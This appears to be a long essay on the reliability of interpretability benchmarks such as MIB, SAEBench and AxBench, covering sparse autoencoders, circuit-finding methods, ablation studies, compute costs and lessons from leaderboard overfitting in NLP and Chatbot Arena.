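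Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested a related idea by replacing the automatic descriptions with labels from people. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each post, calculate the share of tokens on which each latent is active.
2. Predict that a post has a certain tag if this share exceeds a threshold, and measure how well the prediction agrees with the users' tags.
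3. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts, and latents with a low output score.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

They then steered Gemma-2-9B with these latents and scored the answers as AxBench does. On several forums, the SAEs scored far above AxBench's published result for SAEs and close to its result for LoRA, but still below prompting. The team had tuned the procedure on one layer and seven forums, and it also worked on another layer and four other forums held out from tuning.

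Jørgensen and Hansen chose a steering strength for each latent, and they believe AxBench used one strength for all of them. But the AxBench paper describes choosing a strength for every concept, so this probably doesn't explain the improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random latents and the usual automatic descriptions, their scores were close to AxBench's, which suggests that the choice of latents and labels matters most. The output score contributed little, which is only weak support for Arad's explanation, at least among latents that already match a human label well.

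The comparison with LoRA repeats the problem Melis found in language modelling. The SAEs were tested on new concepts, selected because some latent matched them well, while LoRA's score was the published one for AxBench's concepts. The new concepts were probably easier, because prompting also scored higher on them. LoRA might have improved too if it had been run on "baseball" instead of on descriptions of obscure latents. Jørgensen and Hansen have shown that some SAE latents steer well and that AxBench underestimated the best ones. To show that SAEs match LoRA, they would have to train LoRA on the new concepts.

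### Would better SAEs close the gap?

In MIB's causal variable track, SAE latents also lost to a baseline with no learned features. When methods had to locate the answer to the easier ARC questions in Gemma-2-2B, SAE latents scored 70%, neurons 82% and DAS 88%. DAS has the advantage of supervision, so the loss to neurons, which nobody trained to be interpretable, is more informative.

One defence of SAEs is that Mueller and colleagues used off-the-shelf ones, as did AxBench and Kantamneni's main experiments. For Gemma-2-2B, AxBench steered the instruction-tuned model with SAEs trained on the base model, because no others were available. These results apply to the SAEs that researchers could download, and a design such as Matryoshka might do better.

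Kantamneni's team checked this for probing, using eight architectures from the SAEBench collection published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the spread between SAEs was much larger than the improvement. If progress on SAEBench's other metrics had made latents much more useful for detecting concepts, it should have been visible here. The check doesn't cover steering or MIB's interventions, where the quality of the decoder's directions matters more. The defence could still hold on those tasks, but someone would have to run the newer designs to find out.

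### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

The strongest defence of SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody thought to look for. Every test described so far starts from a named concept, so none of them measures this ability. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that supervised methods, unlike SAEs, need a list of concepts in advance, and suggest that the two could complement each other.

The defence is logically sound, because losing to logistic regression on 113 labelled datasets doesn't show that SAEs are useless for exploration. But defenders can't combine this argument with the evidence from steering. The latents that steered well in Jørgensen and Hansen's experiment were identified using users' tags, so their success depended on the labels that SAEs are supposed to make unnecessary.

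Kantamneni's team made two small discoveries. The first was in CoLA, a part of GLUE that labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that was active on ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and many of the disputed sentences did look wrong. The team asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the models' majority verdict differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them. The second was in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that separated the two fairly well responded mostly to punctuation, which led the team to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

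In both cases, the team later showed that logistic regression could have led to the same finding. They take this as evidence that SAEs weren't needed, but a flaw is much easier to find with a second tool after using the first to learn where to look. The CoLA latent also did better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, perhaps because the SAE was never trained on the wrong labels. Still, both discoveries started from labelled datasets, so they are only partial examples of finding something unexpected.

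Discovery also depends on whether people can tell what a latent represents. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a researcher browsing the descriptions would have missed it.

The discovery defence also needs testing against a strong baseline. Organisers could plant unusual behaviours in a model, keep them secret, and give several teams the same number of hours to find them. Some teams would have SAEs, while others would only read the model's answers or use another language model to look for patterns in them. If the teams with SAEs found more of the behaviours, the result would show an advantage of SAEs that no labelled dataset can measure.

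## What do the rankings leave out about why a method works and what it costs?

If a new method still beats a well-tuned baseline, the gain is probably real, but the score doesn't show which part of the method produced the gain or how much computation the method used. Critics of machine learning complained about both omissions before interpretability had leaderboards.

### What worked, and why

By 2018, several researchers were arguing that standards of evidence in machine learning had not risen as fast as the scores. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes papers that propose several changes at once and report only their combined effect, even though sometimes just one of the changes is responsible. These papers skip the ablation study, in which researchers remove one part of the method (not of the network) at a time and measure the score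 again. They therefore contain too little work, even though the number of changes makes them seem to contain more. In some cases none of the advertised changes is responsible, as when Melis and colleagues found that a tuned LSTM beat the newer models meant to replace it.

Lipton and Steinhardt also object to guesses presented as explanations. One of their examples is batch normalisation, a widely used technique for training networks. The paper that introduced it claimed that it works by reducing shifts in the distribution of a network's activations during training, but never specified how to measure those shifts. Other researchers were already repeating this explanation as a well-known fact by the time later work suggested that it may be wrong.

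Authors should therefore ask what worked and why, in addition to how well it worked. An ablation study can show what worked without showing why. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest testing an explanation by asking whether you would rely on it to make a prediction or to get a system working.

### Dividing the credit in MIB

MIB's results allow a small ablation study of its best method. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores a connection by multiplying the change in its signal by a slope, and researchers have tried to improve both factors. The change depends on what replaces the signal. Mean ablation uses an average value, while counterfactual ablation uses the signal's value on the changed sentence. Integrated gradients improves the slope by averaging it over several steps.

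The table shows the CMD scores (lower is better) that Mueller and colleagues report for indirect object identification. The last column shows EAP-IG-inputs, the best method overall.

| Language model | Mean ablation | Counterfactual ablation | Counterfactual ablation with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
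| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The whole gain on GPT-2 came from changing the ablation, whereas integrated gradients accounts for 0.13 of the 0.16 gain on Qwen. If a paper had reported only the first and last columns, readers would probably have credited integrated gradients for both gains, since the method is named after it.

The same comparison over all 11 combinations of task and model makes integrated gradients look less important for CMD. Counterfactual ablation improves every result and lowers the average from 0.191 to 0.075. Adding integrated gradients lowers it only to 0.068, with four results better, three worse and four the same. Without the Qwen result in the table, adding integrated gradients makes the average slightly worse, raising it from 0.068 to 0.073.

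Integrated gradients helps much more on CPR, where higher is better. Counterfactual ablation raises the average from 0.47 to 0.93, and integrated gradients raises it again to 1.56, improving all 11 results. Counterfactual ablation sometimes lowers CPR. For indirect object identification in Qwen, it reduces the score from 0.71 to 0.26, and integrated gradients then raises it to 1.63.

The two metrics may differ because MIB uses the sign of each connection's score when it builds circuits for CPR but ignores it for CMD. If integrated gradients mainly corrects signs, it should help CPR more. This is a guess, but it passes part of Lipton and Steinhardt's test because it predicts that connections whose scores change sign should account for most of the gain in CPR.

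A complete experiment would also need to test mean ablation with integrated gradients, a combination MIB doesn't report. If it also scored 0.03 on GPT-2, either change would have been enough by itself, and it would be arbitrary to credit only one. If it scored 0.29, the improvement would be due entirely to counterfactual ablation.

### Practising for the test

Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual ablation to do well because it focuses on the exact distinction between the two sentences and because it resembles the evaluation, which also uses counterfactual values. The focus helps someone who wants to know how the model makes that distinction, but the resemblance can raise a method's score even if the method hasn't found a better circuit.

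On the one model whose circuit is known, EAP had an AUROC of 0.78 with mean ablation and 0.73 with counterfactual ablation, so the large advantage of counterfactual ablation on CMD did not carry over. This evidence is weak because it comes from one small model and one score per method.

A more direct test would score every circuit twice, once with counterfactual values outside the circuit and once with mean values. If each kind of circuit beat the other under the ablation used to find it, much of the gain from 0.191 to 0.075 would reflect the match between method and test. If circuits found with counterfactual ablation scored better both times, that would be much stronger evidence that they are better circuits.

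### Explanations that need testing

SAEBench's main result makes it clearer what worked. The Matryoshka SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained use the same rule as BatchTopK SAEs to decide which latents are active, and both were trained on the same data. Comparing the two therefore serves as an ablation of the nested groups, which are the main difference between them.

Matryoshka SAEs keep concepts separate as the dictionary grows, while most other designs get worse at this. Why nesting helps is less certain. The team hypothesizes that the other designs get worse because of feature splitting, in which a larger SAE breaks one general latent into several narrower ones. Nested groups should prevent this.

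Karvonen and colleagues checked whether larger SAEs score lower just because SCR removes a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a larger dictionary. Twenty latents are 0.5% of a dictionary with 4,000 entries but only 0.03% of one with 65,000. They compared scores over a range of removal sizes, and the designs without nesting still got worse as the dictionary grew, so the fixed number alone doesn't seem to explain the decline.

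That makes feature splitting more plausible but doesn't confirm it. The check also relied on SCR, which Chanin later found gives worse SAEs higher scores on synthetic data when it removes 50 or more latents. The absorption scores are separate evidence, since they also worsened with size for the other designs but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. But absorption and splitting are different faults, and Karvonen and colleagues mention both as possible causes.

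A direct test would count the splits, using the number of main latents that the absorption metric finds for each letter as a rough measure. If the hypothesis is right, this number should grow with dictionary size in BatchTopK SAEs but hardly at all in Matryoshka SAEs, and the SAEs that split most should separate concepts worst.

The explanation for the success of one of the shared task's best entries has weaker support. Arad and colleagues say that Nikankin and colleagues' changes to how connections are selected, including the filter for unstable ones, "may have a regularizing effect". They don't propose a way to measure this effect, though they call for finer comparisons of when and why each method succeeds.

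Nikankin's team left the filter out of the combination they chose for CMD. If they submitted that combination, filtering can't explain their strong CMD scores. This is better than the situation Lipton and Steinhardt described, because the team tested the changes separately. But the ranking lists the entry under a label that joins all three changes, which hides what the team found.

### What a leaderboard rewards

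Cost is easier to measure than an explanation is to test, but most leaderboards have ignored it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky analyse this omission with a tool from economics, the utility function, which gives the benefit that a consumer gets from a product. They treat a leaderboard as though it were a consumer of models and compare it with the people who use them:

U_leaderboard = g(rank)

U_practitioner = h(accuracy, compactness, speed, robustness, fairness, …)

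The utility functions of leaderboards and practitioners never fall when one of their inputs improves, but otherwise they can have very different shapes. The leaderboard's utility is a step function of accuracy, because greater accuracy raises a model's utility only if the model overtakes another. A practitioner can benefit from any improvement in accuracy, or from a smaller or faster model. A model too expensive for anyone to run could therefore have the highest possible utility for the leaderboard and none for practitioners.

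In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's example, a simple word-sequence model scores 78% on some task, an LSTM scores 81% and a large model based on BERT scores 92%. Many users might want a light model that scores 85%, but a developer has little reason to submit one because it would rank below the large model. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that people build efficient models anyway. DistilBERT, for instance, is 40% smaller than BERT and 60% faster, and keeps 97% of BERT's measured language ability. They claim that leaderboards don't encourage such work, even though there is demand for it.

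No single ranking can suit every user, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to require figures such as training time, model size, energy use and time per prediction, rather than adopt a better formula for the score. They think voluntary reporting is not enough because developers have little incentive to do it. With these figures, each user could weight what matters to them, filter out models that are too large, and get a personal ranking.

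### What circuits cost

MIB's rankings also leave out runtime and memory, although Mueller and colleagues discuss both in the text. Attribution methods such as EAP exist to avoid the heavy computation of exact patching, so interpretability researchers, like the makers of DistilBERT, have worked on efficiency without the incentive of a leaderboard. The table compares three of these methods by their average scores over the 11 results and by how the number of forward passes (runs of the model) grows. All three use counterfactual ablation.

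| Method | Forward passes grow with | Average CMD (lower is better) | Average CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | nothing (fixed number) | 0.075 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | steps | 0.068 | 1.56 |
| EAP-IG-activations | steps × layers | 0.095 | 1.30 |

MIB uses five steps. On a model with 32 layers, such as Llama-3.1-8B, EAP-IG-activations needs roughly 32 times as many passes as EAP-IG-inputs, and its average score is worse on both metrics. Someone who cares only about CMD might reasonably choose plain EAP, which needs even less computation and is almost as good. For CPR, the extra steps of EAP-IG-inputs seem well worthwhile.

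Exact patching and optimal ablation, which learns the replacement values, took too long to run on the larger models, and uniform gradient sampling, which learns which connections to keep, needed too much memory. Each of these three methods has scores for only three of the 11 combinations. The shared task left even more gaps. In Arad and colleagues' tables, 34 of the 55 cells for the five submitted circuit methods are empty.

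Arad and colleagues point out that a team may have lacked memory, or access to graphics chips before the deadline, so an empty cell doesn't prove that a method takes a lot of compute. But empty cells can distort an average, and a method could rank higher because it takes too much compute to run on the hardest tasks. Hybrid-Ens has three CMD scores, which average 0.030. EAP-IG-inputs averages 0.043 on the same three combinations and 0.068 on all 11, which include the difficult science questions. Comparing the averages of whatever cells were filled would make the lead of Hybrid-Ens look almost three times as large as it is on the three combinations they share.

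Hybrid-Ens also has to run all four methods it combines, which its single score doesn't show. Arad and colleagues did not evaluate runtime, but they say a direct comparison would help researchers decide which methods are worth running.

SAEBench limits how long an evaluation takes, but not how much computation is used to train the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues required the evaluation to finish within one to two hours per SAE so that researchers could test ideas quickly. They trained every dictionary size on the same amount of text, and training computation grows in proportion to dictionary size, so an SAE with 65,000 latents took about 16 times as much computation as one with 4,000. The larger SAE's higher scores on some metrics come from more computation as well as a larger dictionary.

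Karvonen and colleagues also scored two designs at several points during training and found that many metrics had reached most of their final value after 50 million tokens, a tenth of the full run. A developer with little money could use that result to plan a cheaper comparison, though the researchers warn that small numerical gains later in training may matter a lot in practice.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's remedy would suit MIB, whose website already lets visitors filter the results by task and model. The organisers would have to rely on entrants for figures on compute and memory, because circuit teams do the heavy computation on their own machines. Hours on different hardware are hard to compare, so the number of passes through the model and the peak memory would be more useful. Computing requirements probably matter less here than for a chatbot that answers millions of questions, since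 a researcher may need to find a circuit only once. They matter most when they determine whether a method can be used on a large model at all.

### Can the explanation wait?

Not knowing why a method works does more harm in interpretability than in most of machine learning. If a translation system improves for unknown reasons, its users still get better translations, and a bilingual reader can check them. A circuit is a claim about how a model works, and usually nobody has the right answer to check it against, so researchers have to judge it partly by how the method found it. If a method scores well because its ablation matches the benchmark's, its circuit may mislead someone who uses it to predict the model's behaviour, and they couldn't tell from the score.

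Knowing why a method works also helps researchers predict where else it will work. Plain EAP with counterfactual ablation did as well as EAP-IG-inputs on GPT-2, but on the same task in Qwen its CMD was 0.15, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs. Unless researchers know what makes Qwen different, they can't tell from these scores whether a new model will behave like Qwen or like GPT-2.

The best reply is that a reliable ranking can come first and the explanation later. Some readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's drafts made a similar argument, comparing research to stochastic gradient descent, a training method that takes quick, noisy steps and tends to reach a solution sooner than one that computes each step exactly. The paper behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition combined several techniques without ablation studies, and researchers later found some of them unnecessary. Few people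 would have wanted the paper delayed for those studies. Researchers other than those who built a system can also work out why it succeeds.

MIB supports this reply. Mueller and colleagues ran many versions of the same method on the same tasks and published every score, so an outsider can work out in a few minutes how much ablation and integrated gradients each contribute to the scores. Without a shared benchmark, they would have had to rerun the experiments. But the reply depends on the ranking being reliable, and a lead of 0.007 on CMD that disappears when one result is left out gives later researchers very little to explain.

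Delay is also harder to justify when the missing experiment is easy to run. Lipton and Steinhardt accept the exception for the 2012 paper because its results were so important and its experiments so demanding. They say their standards often require only a few extra days of work. Combining mean ablation with integrated gradients should take about as many passes as EAP-IG-inputs, which Mueller and colleagues ran on all four language models.

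## How far does the comparison with NLP hold?

Putting the ranking first and the explanation later only makes sense if people can trust the ranking. Rankings in machine learning have held up better than many researchers feared, which is some evidence against the critics of SOTA-chasing.

### Rankings that survived reuse

When thousands of teams repeatedly adjust their methods based on their scores on one test set, they may end up fitting its peculiarities. Recht and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for this in the best-known test in computer vision. They ran existing models on new images collected by the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and leads on the old images grew slightly on the new ones. If teams had gained mainly by fitting the old test set, those leads should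 have shrunk. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how Recht's team selected the new images.

Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied over 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. During a competition, entrants see their scores on one part of the test data, but the final ranking uses another part. Entrants who had overfitted to the first part should have scored lower on the second, but the researchers found little evidence of such drops.

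Moritz Hardt, in his recent book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argues that rankings often carry over to new data even when the scores don't. Part of the reason is that two methods tested on the same questions share much of their luck. If each score has a standard error of σ, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

standard error of the difference = σ√(2(1 − ρ))

A score of 90% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 1.3 points if their errors are independent, but only 0.6 if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. This is because, when errors are correlated, an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores and may hardly change the difference.

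This defence covers only errors that affect all methods alike. Recht and Roelofs tested models on new examples but kept the scoring rule, which for ImageNet was agreement with labels that people had checked. Similarly, a new set of sentences for MIB, scored by the same CPR formula, would probably preserve its ranking. But the formula may favour methods that resemble the evaluation, such as those that use counterfactual ablation. If so, those methods would have the same advantage on the new sentences.

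### Too few benchmarks?

Some interpretability researchers think their field has suffered from having too few benchmarks. They argue that in the rest of machine learning, a public score quickly eliminates bad ideas, so people can work fast with weak statistics and still make progress. Interpretability researchers adopted the same habits without the public score. Saliency maps, studies of single neurons and SAEs all caused great excitement before later work showed that many of the findings were noise or held only in selected cases.

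In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) showed how easily this can happen. They applied standard neuroscience methods, including a version of ablation, to a chip whose design is completely known. The methods produced results that looked like findings but did not explain how the chip processes information.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) make a similar argument for NLP, although they consider its benchmarks broken. They say that without a trustworthy measure, newcomers are discouraged from contributing, and specialists can pick evaluation settings that hide a lack of progress.

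The short history of SAEs supports this argument. It took shared comparisons such as MIB and AxBench to show how often SAEs lose to simpler methods. Benchmarks are supposed to produce results like these, which were unwelcome to many people who had worked on SAEs.

Interpretability benchmarks are still less reliable than tests with known answers, so researchers need to run controls and repeat experiments even when a method scores well.

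### Criticism that goes out of date

Critics can also exaggerate. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, describes how NLP researchers came to understate what their systems could do, often in reaction to hype. In one of his examples, a 2017 study, Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to the passages of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The best system they studied fell from 81 to 39 on one version of the altered test. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on that version, with about half the error rate of the earlier system. Yet papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems.

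Delays in analysis make this worse. Bowman randomly sampled ten analyses of pretrained models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, from 2018. A reader of such literature compares the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. On one commonsense task in SuperGLUE, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the later DeBERTa reached 96%.

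As in NLP, methods in interpretability go out of date, but so do the models they explain. MIB's four ordinary language models date from 2019 and 2024, and its poor results for SAEs apply only to the off-the-shelf SAEs it tested.

Bowman's practical worry is that researchers will lose credibility. A company that sees its system working has little reason to trust researchers who claim that it doesn't, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about harm. Similarly, someone who has watched a latent steer a model won't be persuaded that SAEs are useless, and may stop listening to the better-supported criticism of SCR and TPP.

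### Four teams

The NLP critiques describe what happens under heavy competition, and interpretability has had little competition so far. The 2025 shared task on MIB attracted four teams with ten methods. Three teams entered eight methods between them for finding circuits, and one team entered two for finding causal variables. Nobody entered the causal variable track's tests on indirect object identification or the ARC science questions.

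The four teams were not all independent competitors. Eight of the nine people who submitted the causal variable methods also belonged to the nine-person team behind Hybrid-Ens. Two of the seven members of Nikankin's team, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, were among the organisers of the shared task. Michael Hanna and Atticus Geiger, who helped invent the strongest baselines in the two tracks, also helped design MIB. Such overlap is common in a small field and isn't evidence of unfair scoring, but it means few outsiders have tried to beat the benchmark.

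SAEBench's use is harder to measure because developers can run it themselves without entering a competition. Chanin, one of its co-authors, calls it the de facto standard, but this is a judgement rather than a count of papers.

MIB has too few entries to tell whether reuse is making its test sets less reliable. Suppose ten methods, each with 90% accuracy, are tested on 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, the winner's score would be about 1.5 points too high on average. With 100 methods, it would be 2.4 points too high. Choosing the best of ten methods therefore can't distort the winning score much on the larger tests, but it could on the test with 50 questions.

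The greater danger comes from people who use one score to design their next entry. MIB's private set prevents developers from training on the test questions or choosing a method by looking at them. But its scores still reveal something about the questions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, described an extreme case in which an entrant learns the answers from the scores alone. Here is a simple version for a test of n yes-or-no questions:

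1. Submit k lists of random answers and record their scores.
2. Reverse every answer in each list that scored below 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the lists now give.

Each list is now slightly better than chance on these particular questions, and the majority vote combines the small advantages. The expected accuracy is roughly:

Φ(√(2k / (πn)))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 1,000 questions, an entrant who knows nothing about the subject would reach an accuracy of about 53% with ten lists, 60% with 100 and 79% with 1,000. On new questions, the entrant's accuracy would return to 50%.

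A circuit isn't a list of answers, so this attack wouldn't work directly on MIB. But a developer could make random changes to a circuit's importance scores and keep those that improved its result on the private test. The Kaggle results suggest that ordinary competitors do much less damage than the worst case allows. Once many methods have both public and private scores on MIB, researchers could compare them, as Roelofs did, to see whether the same is true there. Hybrid-Ens had similar gains on the two sets, which is encouraging, but it is only one entry. This comparison may not be possible for RAVEL, where the shared task's largest gains on causal variables occurred, because Arad and colleagues list only one test set for it.

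### What happened on a busy leaderboard

Chatbot Arena shows what can happen when competition is much stronger. Visitors to its website enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a score that predicts how often it will win. On the usual scale, if models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, then:

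probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the organisers let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

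The best of several scores is biased upwards even when all the versions are the same. To show this, the team submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so noise could easily explain the 17-point gap. If these are 95% margins, each score has a standard error of roughly 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 22 points by luck.

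Choosing the best of several versions yields a larger gain when the versions differ, as real ones do. Two variants of a bigger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. For normally distributed scores, the first would require a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions and the second about 27. The smaller standard deviation fits the two real variants better, though one pair is weak evidence. Part of the gain may also come from choosing a version that really is better.

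Private testing also gave companies more prompts and votes to learn from. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data barely helped on other tasks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, another 2025 paper, also warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* acknowledges that many of the people behind it work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena's organisers have disputed some of the paper's claims, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on those claims.

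The shared task on MIB shows a mild, openly declared form of selection. Arad and colleagues received eight circuit methods but report only the top methods from each submission, so their tables contain five. Readers therefore see some methods that outperformed others from the same team, but not how many others there were or how much worse they did.

SAEBench is more exposed. Developers can evaluate an SAE as often as they like on their own machines, so private testing is the normal way to use the benchmark. On the larger Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin evaluated repeatedly, a developer who ran TPP ten times, with 50 latents removed, and reported the best result could expect the mean score plus 1.54 standard deviations:

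0.094 + 1.54 × 0.021 ≈ 0.126

That is a third higher for the same SAE. The same selective reporting would add less than 0.002 to RAVEL's final score, so less noisy metrics also protect against this practice.

Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a provider can test, for example to three at once. MIB could adopt both rules easily, since its organisers run the private test. Nobody could enforce the rules for SAEBench, but authors could state how many SAEs they trained and how often they evaluated each one.

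### Where interpretability differs

Interpretability benchmarks lack human-labelled answers, so their problems are harder to find than those in NLP were. The evidence from ImageNet is also weaker here, because the new ImageNet images came with labels that measured the same thing as the original labels.

However, the lack of human labels makes larger tests cheaper. Bowman and Dahl calculate that 500,000 language examples, each labelled by ten people, would cost over $1 million even on optimistic assumptions. A program can generate another thousand sums, or sentences about people giving each other things, along with the right answers. Running the language model then becomes the main expense.

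A small community has less of the competitive pressure that distorts scores, and its members often know the weaknesses of their own tests. Chanin, for example, co-wrote SAEBench and then published the audit that found two of its metrics unreliable. But a small community also has fewer people tuning baselines, repeating experiments or looking for errors. If little overfitting is visible, the benchmark may be sound, or it may just be that few people have tried to exploit it.

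Interpretability benchmarks also use interpretability methods to produce their scores, which has no close counterpart in GLUE. SAEBench depends on probes and automatic descriptions, and MIB depends on ablation. If probing or ablation generally misleads researchers, the benchmark may reward methods that are wrong in the same way. Scores can also change when the tools change. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a stronger language model might produce better descriptions and raise every SAE's automated interpretability score, so new results could no longer be compared with old ones.

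This dependence makes the NLP critiques more worrying for interpretability, but progress in the field can also improve its tests. For example, a better way to find the direction for a concept would improve the absorption metric. Maintainers would then have to rescore old methods, which they can do only if developers publish their SAEs and circuits.

### Four criteria for a sound benchmark

Bowman and Dahl propose four criteria for benchmarks of language understanding. The first is validity, which means that if one system clearly beats another, this should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, explains that this requires an argument that the test needs a particular ability, and that the argument is stronger if success carries over to other tests of the same ability.

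SAEBench meets this standard on only some of its metrics, since SCR and TPP sometimes rank worse SAEs higher. MIB's argument is clearer because MIB defines what a good method should find and checks for it by intervening on the model. But its circuit scores have trouble meeting Schlangen's second requirement, since methods with a good CMD on other models don't always do well on the model with a known circuit.

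The second criterion is reliable labels. Bowman and Dahl want designers to remove careless mistakes and to deal with examples on which reasonable people disagree. They cite a finding that about 20% of examples in several entailment datasets are significantly ambiguous. MIB and SAEBench's first-letter task both do well here, because a sum, a sentence about Ann and Tom, or the first letter of a word has one right answer. The newer sae-probes metric is less reliable, because its datasets include CoLA, which has many doubtful labels. But both benchmarks can meet this criterion and still lack the most important answers, because labels for the inputs don't show which circuit or latent is correct.

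Bowman and Dahl's third criterion is statistical power. They suggest using a few thousand examples to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the errors, but they estimate that detecting it takes 100 times as many examples. None of MIB's private test sets is that large, and the multiple-choice set is far too small to detect a one-point lead. The designers could enlarge the multiple-choice set quite easily, because the model only has to repeat the colour of an object named in the prompt. SAEBench has enough power to detect large differences between designs, but it can detect small ones only on its less noisy metrics.

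The last criterion is that a benchmark should not reward models with harmful social biases. This doesn't apply directly to a circuit or an SAE, because either can correctly reveal a social bias in the language model. SCR even tests whether an SAE can isolate gender bias. Bowman and Dahl's remedy does carry over. They suggest evaluating every entry on a set of extra tests alongside the main one. For interpretability, these tests could use random controls and models with known circuits.

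NLP's experience suggests that making such tests available is not enough. SuperGLUE required entrants to run a gender bias test before they could see their other results, but most papers left out the bias result. MIB's organisers could refuse to rank a method until it has a score on the model with a known circuit. In the published tables, none of the shared task's entries has one.

### Should measurable tasks steer the field?

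In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should start from a problem that matters for safety and check their progress on a measurable task. They also recommended trying simple methods first and using complicated ones only if the simple ones fail. The team had become disappointed with attempts to reverse-engineer networks completely, partly because it had found that linear probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent.

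In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published the same month, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal of fully understanding how networks work. He points to progress in finding simpler, more faithful circuits. Part of that progress comes from training models in which most connections are zero, so that the circuit for a task can be small enough for a person to study.

The pragmatic programme removes a main difference from NLP. If the task is to detect harmful prompts, researchers can label the prompts and count the mistakes without knowing the model's true features. They can also compare an interpretability method with a probe, a better prompt or any other approach. But the older critiques then apply almost unchanged. The labels may contain artifacts, the choice of task may determine which method scores best, and a detector may learn to recognise the style of the test prompts.

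Defenders of full reverse engineering have a serious objection to guiding research by task performance. On easy tasks, methods that need no understanding of the model will often win, as logistic regression and prompting have done. If researchers drop every approach that loses to these methods, they may drop one that would later have helped on problems where nobody has labels or knows what to ask for. Pragmatists can reply that an approach must eventually show some advantage, and that its defenders have set no deadline for this.

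The disagreement depends largely on whether partial understanding brings measurable benefits. A contest to find behaviours hidden in a model could test this. A win for circuits or SAEs would support the ambitious programme, but a loss would be harder to interpret, because the programme's defenders expect the main benefits only when the understanding is much more complete.

The ambitious programme can't avoid measurement either. Gao's approach needs a measure for comparing how simple and faithful circuits are, and researchers competing to find the smallest circuit may tailor their methods to that measure, as others have done with CPR.
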